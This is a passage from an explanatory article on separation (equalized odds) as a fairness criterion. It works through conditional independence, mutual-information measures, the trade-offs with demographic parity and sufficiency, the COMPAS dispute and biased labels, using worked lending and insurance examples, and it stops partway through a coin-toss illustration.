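# Separation as a fairness criterion: conditional independence given the true label, and how conditional maximal correlation measures it

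## What does it mean for a prediction to be independent of a protected attribute given the true label?

Separation is a statistical fairness criterion that a model satisfies when its predictions give no information about a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age, beyond what the true outcome gives. For a bank that lends money, this means that the chance of approval is the same in every group among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced the criterion as "equalized odds". They stated it for variables of any kind but worked mostly with yes-or-no predictions, and the name now usually refers to that case. The general name, separation, appears in *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan.

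The definition uses four variables. X stands for the features the model receives about a person, such as income, credit history, and occupation. A is the protected attribute. Y is the true label, the outcome that the model is meant to predict. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the prediction, which may be a class (approve or refuse) or a score (an estimated chance of repayment). The model computes Ŷ from X, or from both X and A. The "true" label is the one recorded in the data. In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) explicitly assume that this recorded label is unbiased, and anyone who conditions on Y makes the same assumption.

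### Independence within each stratum

Two variables are independent when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. In symbols, Ŷ and A are independent, written Ŷ ⊥ A, when for every pair of values

P(Ŷ=ŷ, A=a) = P(Ŷ=ŷ) · P(A=a).

That condition on its own is a different fairness criterion, demographic parity. Separation applies the same test after sorting people by their true label. All the cases that share one value of Y form a stratum, and separation holds when Ŷ and A are independent inside every stratum:

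P(Ŷ=ŷ, A=a | Y=y) = P(Ŷ=ŷ | Y=y) · P(A=a | Y=y).

The shorthand is Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. Dividing both sides by P(A=a | Y=y), wherever that is not zero, gives the form that Tang and Zhang use for classification:

P(Ŷ=ŷ | A=a, Y=y) = P(Ŷ=ŷ | Y=y).

So if we already know that an applicant would repay, knowing the applicant's group doesn't help us guess what the model will decide. Dividing by the other factor instead gives the equivalent condition P(A=a | Ŷ=ŷ, Y=y) = P(A=a | Y=y), which means that knowing the model's decision doesn't help us guess the applicant's group either.

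Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from group a, of whom 600 would repay, and 1,000 from group b, of whom 300 would repay. The base rates (the share of each group with a positive label) are 60% and 30%. The lender's model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group.

| | Repayers | Repayers approved | Defaulters | Defaulters approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 600 | 480 | 400 | 80 | 560 |
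| Group b | 300 | 240 | 700 | 140 | 380 |
| Both | 900 | 720 | 1,100 | 220 | 940 |

Among the 900 repayers, 480 (53.3%) are both approved and in group a. The share approved is 720/900 = 80% and the share in group a is 600/900 = 66.7%, and their product is also 53.3%. Among the 1,100 defaulters, 80 (7.3%) are both approved and in group a, which matches the product of the two shares, 20% × 36.4% = 7.3%. The joint share factorises in both strata, so separation holds, even though the model approves 56% of group a and only 38% of group b. That difference comes entirely from the different numbers of repayers in the two groups.

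### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

When both Y and Ŷ take only the values 0 and 1, there is very little to match. Inside a stratum the approval rate fixes the refusal rate, so one equation per stratum suffices:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, Y=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b, Y=1)

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, Y=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b, Y=0).

The first line equates the true positive rates of the two groups (80% and 80% in the example), and the second equates their false positive rates (20% and 20%). Together they are equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which keeps only the first line. It requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan in both groups, but requires nothing for those who would default. If the lender approved 280 of the defaulters in group b instead of 140, the false positive rates would be 20% and 40%, which would violate separation but not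 equal opportunity. The second line alone is called "predictive equality", and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) treats equalized odds as the combination of equal opportunity and predictive equality.

Terminology and coding vary between sources. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) uses "equalized odds" for the true-positive condition alone and "equality of opportunity" for the true-positive and false-positive conditions together, the reverse of the usage in Hardt and colleagues. According to *Classification*, credit modellers also often code default, not repayment, as the positive class, which swaps false positives with false negatives. The choice of coding doesn't affect separation, which covers both values of the true label, but it does change equal opportunity, because with default as Y=1 the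 same formula applies to people who default instead of people who repay.

The number of equations grows quickly with the number of classes. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) writes the condition as one equation for each combination of group, true label and predicted class, setting the group's rate equal to the rate over all groups. For two groups and K classes, this gives 4K² linear inequalities, so a ten-class problem has 400.

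A score can take many values, but a lender usually turns it into a decision by approving anyone who scores above a threshold t. If the score satisfies separation, so does the decision at every threshold, as Hardt and colleagues point out. Equal error rates at one threshold don't guarantee that the score satisfies separation, because the groups' error rates can still differ at other thresholds. For a yes-or-no label, Hardt and colleagues test the score with the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as t varies. The score satisfies separation exactly when, at each value of t, both rates are the same for every group.

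### The same condition in bits

The third form of separation comes from information theory, and it turns a yes-or-no condition into a quantity. The entropy of A, H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a), measures in bits how uncertain A is. Mutual information is the average reduction in that uncertainty from learning Ŷ:

I(Ŷ;A) = H(A) − H(A|Ŷ) = Σ P(ŷ,a) log₂ [ P(ŷ,a) / (P(ŷ)P(a)) ].

The conditional version does this calculation inside each stratum and averages the results, weighting each stratum by its size:

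I(Ŷ;A|Y) = Σ P(y) Σ P(ŷ,a|y) log₂ [ P(ŷ,a|y) / (P(ŷ|y)P(a|y)) ].

If a stratum factorises, the fraction equals 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the stratum adds nothing to the total. Every other stratum adds a positive amount that no other term can cancel, so I(Ŷ;A|Y) = 0 exactly when separation holds. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, use this equation to define separation for discrete variables. They read larger values as worse violations, but say the ethical meaning of values between the extremes is an open question. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, proves the equivalence for continuous and mixed variables too.

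Mutual information obeys a chain rule, which splits what a pair of variables reveals into what the first reveals and what the second adds:

I(A;Ŷ,Y) = I(A;Y) + I(A;Ŷ|Y).

In the loan example, the true label carries 0.067 bits about group membership, since repayment is more common in group a. The prediction carries 0.024 bits, but the second term on the right is zero because the prediction adds no information about the group once the label is known. Applying the rule in the other order gives I(A;Ŷ) + I(A;Y|Ŷ), where the last term measures departures from a third criterion, sufficiency. Xu applies the rule to the prediction instead, as I(Ŷ;Y,A) = I(Ŷ;Y) + I(Ŷ;A|Y). The first term is useful information about the outcome, and the second is the violation of separation. For the lender's model, the first term is 0.275 bits and the second is zero.

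A prediction can be independent of the protected attribute given the true label but not unconditionally, or the reverse. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, give a hiring example of each. In the first, the label matches the group 90% of the time and the model predicts the label perfectly, so I(Ŷ;A) is 0.53 bits and I(Ŷ;A|Y) is 0. In the second, the model approves the qualified candidates of one group and the unqualified candidates of the other. If half of each group is qualified, the approval rates are equal and I(Ŷ;A) is 0, but I(Ŷ;A|Y) is 1 bit because the decision determines the group once the label is known.

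### Why a perfect predictor always passes

If Ŷ = Y, everyone with the same true label gets the same prediction. A constant is independent of A, so separation holds whatever the base rates are. A perfect lender would approve 600 people in group a and 300 in group b, with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both. Hardt and colleagues count this compatibility with perfect prediction as a main attraction of the criterion. Useless predictors can also satisfy separation, such as a lender that approves everybody or decides by coin toss.

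They also say that separation becomes easier to achieve as the predictor becomes more accurate. A perfect predictor does satisfy separation, but a smaller gain in accuracy can break it. Suppose the lender buys better data on group a only, and now approves 95% of group a's repayers instead of 80%. Mistakes fall from 400 to 310 out of 2,000 applicants, but separation breaks because the lender still approves 80% of group b's repayers. Hertweck and Räz explain the general case with an identity that follows from the chain rule: I(Ŷ;A|Y) = I(Ŷ;A) + I(Ŷ;Y|A) − I(Ŷ;Y). Greater accuracy increases I(Ŷ;Y), which is subtracted, but it can increase the sum of the other two terms by more.

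### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

One problem with withholding A from the model, an approach known as "fairness through unawareness", is that other features can stand in for A. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), of the lender Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as features that can carry the same information as a protected attribute, and suggests that length of credit history could act as a proxy for age. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives names on a résumé and the combined pages of a browsing history as further examples.

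Features that are each weak proxies for the group can together predict it well. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve in both groups, with means a tenth of a standard deviation apart. If the groups are equally large, guessing the group from this feature succeeds about 52% of the time. With a thousand such features, independent of one another, the success rate rises to about 94%. *Classification* notes that when A is redundant given the other features, a model retrained without A will learn essentially the same function from the redundant encoding.

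Besides the familiar problem of proxies, a model can violate separation using one feature that is plainly relevant to the outcome. Hardt and colleagues describe a case in which repayment depends on income alone, income differs between groups, and the score is income. This score violates separation. In the loan example, suppose applicants with high incomes repay 75% of the time and those with low incomes 25%, in both groups. Base rates of 60% and 30% then imply 700 high earners in group a and 100 in group b. A lender that approves exactly the high earners approves 525 of the 600 repayers in group a (87.5%) but only 75 of the 300 in group b (25%). The lender never looked at A and treated people with the same income identically. The approval rates still differ because income predicts repayment imperfectly, and repayers in group b are far more likely to have a low income.

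The only rule based on income alone that can fix this is to give both income bands the same chance of approval, which amounts to ignoring income. The corrected score that Hardt and colleagues derive takes A as an input and shifts each person's score according to group. Tang and Zhang give the condition under which leaving A out would have been safe: X ⊥ A | Y, meaning that the features themselves satisfy separation. Any prediction computed from such features alone also satisfies separation, but real features will rarely meet this condition. Checking separation requires the joint distribution of Ŷ, A and Y, so a lender that never records A cannot find out whether its model satisfies it.

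### Continuous labels and attributes

Nothing in the definition depends on groups or classes, but the amount to be matched changes a great deal once the variables are continuous. Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022), in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*, write the condition with distribution functions:

P(Ŷ ≤ t | A=a, Y=y) = P(Ŷ ≤ t | Y=y) for every t, a and y.

In car insurance, for example, Y may be the cost of a driver's claims, A the driver's age and Ŷ the premium. Separation allows premiums to rise with claims cost, even if young drivers then pay more on average. But among drivers with the same claims cost, the distribution of premiums must be the same at every age. This is hard to check because each possible cost defines a separate group of drivers, and in a finite dataset most of these groups contain one driver or none. The analyst must also compare conditional distributions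 of premiums, rather than the two error rates per group used in binary classification. *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (2020) points out that these distributions must either be estimated numerically or be assumed to have a convenient form.

A common shortcut is to match only the averages, so that E[Ŷ | A, Y] = E[Ŷ | Y]. For a yes-or-no prediction, this is equivalent to conditional independence, because the mean of a 0-1 variable is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution. For a score, the means can match while the distributions differ greatly. Suppose every repayer in group a scores 0.7, while half the repayers in group b score 0.5 and half score 0.9. Both groups average 0.7, but with a threshold of 0.6 the lender approves all the repayers in group a and half of those in group b. With a threshold of 0.8, it approves none in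 group a and half in group b. Charpentier, discussing demographic parity, calls equality of means the "weak" notion and equality of distributions the "strong" one. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) deliberately targets the weak notion and acknowledges that this leaves other features of the prediction distribution unconstrained.

Ordinary correlation can also miss dependence. Grari and colleagues give the example of a normally distributed variable and its cosine, which have zero linear correlation although the first determines the second exactly. Certifying separation for continuous variables therefore requires a measure that is zero only under full conditional independence. Two such measures are conditional mutual information and a conditional form of the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation obtainable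 over all transformations of the two variables.

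## How does separation differ from demographic parity and sufficiency?

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort most statistical definitions of group fairness under three criteria: demographic parity (which they call "independence"), separation, and sufficiency. Each is an independence condition on the same variables:

- Demographic parity: Ŷ ⊥ A
- Separation: Ŷ ⊥ A | Y
- Sufficiency: Y ⊥ A | Ŷ

For a lender, demographic parity means the same approval rate in every group. Sufficiency swaps the label and the prediction in the definition of separation: among applicants who received the same decision, the share who would repay must be the same in every group. For a yes-or-no decision, this gives two equations:

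P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=b)

P(Y=1 | Ŷ=0, A=a) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=0, A=b).

The share of approved people who repay is the positive predictive value (PPV), and the first equation alone is "predictive parity".

The lender in the loan example satisfies separation but not demographic parity or sufficiency. It approves 56% of group a and 38% of group b, which violates demographic parity. Of the people it approves, 85.7% repay in group a (480 of 560) and 63.2% in group b (240 of 380), which violates sufficiency.

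Two other lenders, considering the same 2,000 applicants, show the opposite failures. The income lender approves exactly the high earners, as before. The quota lender knows in advance who will repay but must approve 450 people from each group.

| Group a / group b | Original lender | Income lender | Quota lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 56% / 38% | 70% / 10% | 45% / 45% |
| Repayers approved | 80% / 80% | 87.5% / 25% | 75% / 100% |
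| Defaulters approved | 20% / 20% | 43.8% / 3.6% | 0% / 21.4% |
| Approved people who repay | 85.7% / 63.2% | 75% / 75% | 100% / 66.7% |
| Refused people who would have repaid | 27.3% / 9.7% | 25% / 25% | 27.3% / 0% |

Each lender satisfies one criterion and violates the other two. The quota lender knows who will repay, but its quota requires it to refuse 150 people in group a who would repay and lend to 150 in group b who will default. Separation and sufficiency would both have allowed it to approve exactly the repayers.

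*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) distinguishes the criteria by whose point of view they reflect. Demographic parity and separation reflect the point of view of the person the model judges, and sufficiency reflects the decision maker's. For example, an applicant who would repay a loan cares about the chance that applicants who would repay are approved, while a lender reviewing approved applicants cares about the chance that they will repay.

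A score satisfies sufficiency if people with the same score have the same chance of a positive label in every group. This is nearly the same as calibration within groups, where, in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have a positive label. Barocas and colleagues show that relabelling the values of a sufficient score is enough to calibrate it. They also note that ordinary training often produces approximate sufficiency, provided the features reveal the group, because the best possible score, E[Y|X], is calibrated in every group that the features define.

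Unlike separation, sufficiency does not carry over from a score to the decisions based on it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can violate predictive parity at a given threshold. If approved people mostly score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, the two sets of approved people will repay at different rates, even though each score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups.

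### What each criterion lets the attribute influence

Demographic parity requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the attribute. Separation allows a dependence between them only if it disappears once we condition on the true label, as it does for the original lender. Sufficiency requires the prediction to contain all the information that the attribute provides about the outcome, so a lender who has seen the score learns nothing more about repayment from the applicant's group. All three criteria describe probabilities, not causes.

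Equating the chain rule's two ways of splitting I(A;Ŷ,Y) puts all three criteria into one equation:

I(A;Ŷ) + I(A;Y|Ŷ) = I(A;Y) + I(A;Ŷ|Y).

The left side adds the violations of demographic parity and sufficiency, and the last term on the right is the violation of separation. I(A;Y) measures how much base rates differ between groups, and the choice of model can't change it. In bits, the equation is 0.024 + 0.043 = 0.067 + 0 for the original lender and 0.296 + 0 = 0.067 + 0.229 for the income lender.

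Separation therefore limits the information the prediction can give about the group, I(A;Ŷ), to at most I(A;Y), which is 0.067 bits here. Sufficiency requires I(A;Ŷ) to be at least I(A;Y). Demographic parity requires I(A;Ŷ) to be zero, which is less than I(A;Y) whenever base rates differ. So demographic parity and sufficiency can't both hold unless the label is independent of the group. This proof needs no other assumption, and it works for any number of groups, labels or score values. In lending, if approval rates are the same in every group, and so are the repayment rates among approved people and among refused people, then the groups' overall repayment rates must be equal too.

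### Separation and demographic parity

Separation and demographic parity conflict under narrower conditions. Write p for a group's base rate, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, which separation makes equal across groups. A group's approval rate is then

P(Ŷ=1 | A) = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · p.

Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives the approval gap:

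(TPR − FPR) · (p_a − p_b).

In the loan example this product is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the difference between 56% and 38%. Demographic parity requires the product to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR. If TPR = FPR, the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which makes the decision useless as a prediction. The same argument works for a score if we replace the two rates with the probabilities of each score value among repayers and among defaulters.

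The formula also shows that, under separation, the approval gap widens as the lender gets better at telling repayers from defaulters, up to the full 30-point difference in base rates.

This proof requires a label with only two values, as Barocas and colleagues note. Suppose applicants can repay on time, repay late or default, and a lender approves 90%, 50% and 10% of them, respectively, in both groups. If these three types make up 40%, 20% and 40% of group a but 20%, 60% and 20% of group b, the lender approves half of each group. Separation and demographic parity both hold, even though repayment outcomes are distributed differently in the two groups and the decision depends on those outcomes.

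Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, make a similar argument about average scores. If repayers have the same average score in both groups, and defaulters do too, the overall averages must differ when the base rates differ. They omit the exception for useless scores. If everyone gets the same score, all the averages are equal whatever the base rates.

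### Separation and sufficiency

The conflict between separation and sufficiency follows from the formula for the share of approved people who repay:

PPV = TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)).

It is easier to read as odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) · p / (1 − p).

The original lender has TPR/FPR = 80/20 = 4 in both groups, so the odds of repayment are 4 times as high among approved applicants as among all applicants. In group a, the odds rise from 1.5 to 6, a repayment rate of 85.7%. In group b, they rise from 3/7 to 12/7, a rate of 63.2%. The rates among approved applicants differ because the groups started from different odds.

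The formula leaves some special cases. These cases assume that the label is yes-or-no, that base rates differ, and that each group contains both repayers and defaulters. If FPR = 0, everyone approved repays in both groups, so predictive parity holds along with separation. But sufficiency also requires equal repayment rates among the people refused. A lender that approves half the repayers in each group and no defaulters refuses 700 people in group a, of whom 42.9% would have repaid, and 850 in group b, of whom 17.6% would have. This difference disappears only if the lender approves every repayer, which makes the prediction perfect. If TPR = 0, the only predictor that satisfies both separation and sufficiency approves every defaulter and no repayer, which is a perfect prediction with its labels reversed.

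Chouldechova rearranges the same formula for the false positive rate, writing FNR for the false negative rate, 1 − TPR:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

This equation implies that two groups with the same PPV (below 100%) but different base rates cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The result requires only predictive parity, which is weaker than sufficiency.

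The odds argument applies separately to each value of a score. If the score satisfies separation, a given value multiplies every group's odds by the same factor. When base rates differ, sufficiency can then hold only if each value occurs only among repayers or only among defaulters. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) states this condition as a requirement that some function of the score equal the label with probability one.

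Kleinberg and colleagues prove the conflict from a weaker version of separation, in which only the average scores must match. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y that of repayers, the same in both groups. Calibration makes the total of a group's scores equal to its number of repayers, so for each group

(1 − p) · x + p · y = p.

For base rates of 60% and 30%, this gives 0.4x = 0.6(1 − y) and 0.7x = 0.3(1 − y). The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version: as violations of their conditions shrink to zero, the data must come close to either allowing perfect prediction or having equal base rates.

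All these results apply both criteria to the same output. Barocas and colleagues point out that their proof does not cover a score that satisfies sufficiency combined with a decision that satisfies separation. A lender can keep a calibrated score and choose a different threshold for each group so that the error rates match, although the decisions then violate sufficiency.

### The COMPAS dispute

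The best-known clash between the two criteria concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It gives each defendant a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, with defendants' later criminal records. The label was a new arrest within two years, and ProPublica, a US news organisation, counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Its counts give these figures:

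| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Score of 5 or more | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Score of 5 or more among those with no new arrest (FPR) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Score below 5 among those with a new arrest (FNR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest among those scoring 5 or more (PPV) | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| New arrest among those scoring below 5 | 35.0% | 28.8% |

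ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, which amounts to saying that it violates separation. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the score satisfies predictive parity, and other critics of ProPublica showed that it was well calibrated. The company, now called Equivant, still has a *Response to ProPublica* on its website, which objects that ProPublica's statistics did not account for different base rates.

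The two sides were testing different criteria on the same data. COMPAS clearly violates separation and satisfies sufficiency only approximately, with gaps of about four percentage points among high scorers and six among low scorers. Chouldechova also found that the scores were approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 or higher, but that error rates were unequal across the range of cutoffs.

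If predictive parity holds, different base rates make some imbalance in error rates unavoidable, but they do not determine the size of each gap. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for black defendants. By Chouldechova's equation, this ratio is the product of 1.63 for the odds of a new arrest, 1.38 for the true positive rate, and 0.85 for the slightly higher PPV. Other combinations of errors were possible. Chouldechova calculates that matching the false positive rates at a common PPV would raise the false negative rate for black defendants from 28% to around 70%. Letting the PPVs differ even slightly allows a wide range of other combinations, and Chouldechova prefers this in at least some cases.

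Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the gap in false positives either. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

ProPublica's COMPAS dataset has an error that affects separation and sufficiency differently. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that when ProPublica had less than two years of records on someone, it correctly dropped them if they had no new arrest but wrongly kept them if they did. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data and raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the predictive values substantially, because they depend on the proportion of reoffenders.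 It does not change the false positive rates, which involve only people who did not reoffend, and it hardly changes the false negative rates. The correction therefore affects ProPublica's evidence that COMPAS violates separation less than it affects either side's figures on predictive parity.

A more basic problem is that the label records arrests, not offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people whose label is "no new arrest" may have reoffended. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, tests of either criterion can mislead. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies three causal methods to the dataset and reports bias against Black and Hispanic people with all three. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) notes that the data cover a single county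 and may not generalise to places with different criminal justice practices.

### Partial separation and partial sufficiency

A lender that cannot satisfy both criteria can still ask how close it can come to each. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures violations of calibration and of balanced scores, and calls their sum "total unfairness." In its experiments on COMPAS and other datasets, models with more features were more accurate and had less total unfairness. On COMPAS, standard fairness methods tended to reduce one kind of violation while increasing another, and they also increased the total.

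Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, presented at the FORC conference in 2025, work out which combinations are possible. They start from f-divergences, a family of measures of how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q · f(P/Q),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Taking P as the joint distribution of two variables and Q as the product of their marginals gives a measure of dependence, I_f. The choice f(t) = t log t produces mutual information, and f(t) = (t − 1)² the chi-squared divergence. The deviations from the two criteria are then

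Δ_sep = I_f(A;Ŷ|Y) and Δ_suff = I_f(A;Y|Ŷ).

For these choices of f, each deviation is zero exactly when its criterion holds. Both deviations are averages, so a severe violation in a small group adds little to the total. Benger and Ligett acknowledge this possible objection but warn that taking the maximum instead can give too much weight to rare cases.

Suppose the joint distribution of X, Y and A is fixed and predictors can use only X, possibly with randomisation. Δ_sep can then take any value from zero, which a constant prediction achieves, to I_f(A;X|Y), which a predictor achieves by outputting all the features. The achievable pairs of Δ_sep and Δ_suff form a convex set, so any mixture of two achievable pairs is also achievable. In the loan example with income as the only feature, a lender that ignores income gets Δ_sep = 0 and Δ_suff = 0.067 bits, while one that decides by income gets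 0.229 and 0. A lender that uses each method for half its cases, and records the method as part of the output, gets 0.115 and 0.033.

The lowest possible Δ_suff at each level of Δ_sep forms a curve. If the features contain everything that the group reveals about the label (Y ⊥ A | X), as income does here, the curve never rises and eventually reaches zero, so full sufficiency is possible. Along the falling part of the curve, reducing one violation increases the other. Benger and Ligett infer from the curve's convexity that giving up a little calibration may improve separation by a relatively large amount. Convexity doesn't guarantee this, however, because a straight line is also convex.

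When the features leave out some of this information, even sufficiency on its own may be out of reach. By the chain-rule equation above, and because a prediction computed from X cannot reveal more about the group than X does,

Δ_suff ≥ Δ_sep + I(A;Y) − I(A;X).

If the features reveal less about the group than the label does, the right-hand side is positive and no predictor satisfies sufficiency. Removing A and its proxies from the data can cause this. Benger and Ligett simulated a case in which I(A;X) was 0.035 and I(A;Y) was 0.044, and none of 10,000 random predictors came close to satisfying sufficiency. Processing a prediction further without using other information can't repair the loss, and it can't increase Δ_sep.

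Benger and Ligett also construct a case in which both criteria hold exactly although the groups differ and the prediction is imperfect. A coin is tossed three times, with a probability of heads of 1/2 in one group and 1/4 in the other. The label Y is the exact sequence of heads and tails, which has eight possible values, and Ŷ is the number of heads. Separation holds because the sequence determines the number of heads, regardless of group. Sufficiency holds because, given the number of heads, the order of the tosses doesn't depend on the group. For example, if there are two heads, each of the three possible sequences has probability 1/3 in both groups. The base rates still differ, and knowing that there were two heads isn't enough to tell which sequence occurred.

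Because the label has more than two values, the proofs above do not rule out this case. The general proof by Barocas and colleagues allows more values but assumes that every combination of group, label and prediction has positive probability. That assumption fails here because a sequence of three heads never occurs with a prediction of zero. The count preserves all the information the sequence contains about the group, so I(A;Ŷ) equals I(A;Y), which is both the most that separation allows and the least that sufficiency requires.

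## When is separation the right thing to ask for?

Separation rests on the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, where two people are alike if their true outcomes are the same. The income lender refuses 12.5% of the repayers in group a and 75% of those in group b. A repayer in group b can object that she would have repaid as surely as any repayer in group a, yet faced six times the risk of refusal. The lender can answer that most people on her income default, but she would not have. Under separation, repayers in both groups would face the same risk of refusal, and approval rates could differ between groups by no more than repayment rates do.

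The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the same principle can also support the defenders of COMPAS, who count two people as alike when they have the same score. So the principle doesn't settle which criterion to use. The choice depends on whether the fairness of a decision should be judged by what people actually do or by the evidence available beforehand.

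### Pricing car insurance

An insurer aims to charge each driver the expected cost of their claims, and young drivers claim more. Demographic parity would make the average premium the same at every age. Grari and colleagues note that older drivers would then generally pay more than they cost and young drivers less. They also warn that such cross-subsidies can drive low-risk customers to a competitor, leaving the insurer with the riskier ones. Separation allows average premiums to differ by age when claims do.

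In *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing*, Moriah, Vermet and Charpentier (2023) motivate separation as a requirement that the actual value of the label justify any difference between groups. They find demographic parity counterintuitive when some age groups pose higher risks.

An insurer whose prices must satisfy separation may be unable to pass on the full difference in expected cost between groups, and how much it can pass on depends on how well it can predict claims. Suppose every claim costs €4,000, and 10% of young drivers and 5% of older drivers make one claim each year. The expected annual cost is €400 for a young driver and €200 for an older one. Charging those amounts violates separation, because among drivers who make no claim, the young would pay twice as much as the older ones.

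Now suppose a device in the car flags 80% of the drivers who will claim and 20% of those who won't, at every age. A premium that depends only on the flag satisfies separation. To cover its costs, the insurer charges flagged drivers €980 and the others €79, so young drivers pay €314 on average and older drivers €287. The average premiums differ by only €27, although expected costs differ by €200, and older drivers pay €87 more than they cost. With a perfect device, average premiums would differ by the full €200. The insurance argument for separation is therefore much weaker when the label is hard to predict, as with one year's claims, which depend heavily on luck.

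### When the recorded label is biased

Separation compares people who have the same label in the data. If the label is wrong more often for one group, it compares some people whose true labels differ. Tang and Zhang give the example of a music school that admits violinists. If past admissions serve as the label, we still have to ask whether the committee was unbiased and its procedure reasonable.

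*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports measurements of such a case in US health care. A commercial algorithm selected patients for extra help by predicting their medical costs, as a stand-in for how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients with a given score were considerably sicker. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A test of separation with cost as the label could not reveal the problem, because it would compare Black patients with healthier white patients who had cost the same.

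A biased label can hide unfairness or suggest it where there is none. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 400 offenders, and police arrest 75% of the offenders in group a but only 50% of those in group b. If arrest is the label, a model that predicts every arrest correctly satisfies separation, even though it flags 75% of the offenders in group a and 50% of those in group b.

Now suppose a model flags 80% of offenders and 20% of non-offenders in both groups, and arrests don't depend on the flag. This model satisfies separation for offending. But among people with no arrest, it flags 28.6% in group a and 35% in group b, because a larger share of the unarrested people in group b are offenders. An auditor using arrest records would wrongly report a bias against group b.

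In this example, the true positive rate is 80% in both groups even on the faulty label, because everyone arrested is an offender. Equal opportunity, unlike full separation, can therefore still hold when the label misses some positives, provided the misses are random within each group and the label contains no false positives.

A biased label also causes problems for the alternatives to separation. Sufficiency conditions on the prediction but still compares recorded outcomes, and accuracy compares predictions with the label. Demographic parity doesn't use the label, which is why Moriah and colleagues consider it important when past unfairness has affected the data, but it therefore ignores any accurate information in the label.

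Another reply is to find a better label. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, cites the legal scholar Sandra Mayson's proposal that crime-prediction tools use only arrests for serious violent crime, which are likely to be more reliable than arrests in general. A better label doesn't address Hellman's second worry, that accurate data can record the effects of past injustice. If people abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that uses this fact makes no factual error, but it further disadvantages victims of an earlier injustice. Hellman calls this "compounding injustice". Separation doesn't prevent it, because separation allows predictions to differ between groups whenever the outcome accounts for the difference, whatever caused the outcome.

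### One threshold, different risks

Error rates also depend on how many borderline cases a group contains. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, credits Ian Ayres with first discussing this problem of infra-marginality, and Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel with introducing it to the debate about algorithms. On their view, fairness concerns the marginal cases, so the least promising woman an employer expects to succeed should be exactly as promising as the least promising man the employer expects to succeed. Error rates don't isolate these marginal cases because they also count clear ones.

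In Hedden's example, each person receives a coin marked with its chance of landing heads and goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the mark and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It never uses the room, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict as well.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
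| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
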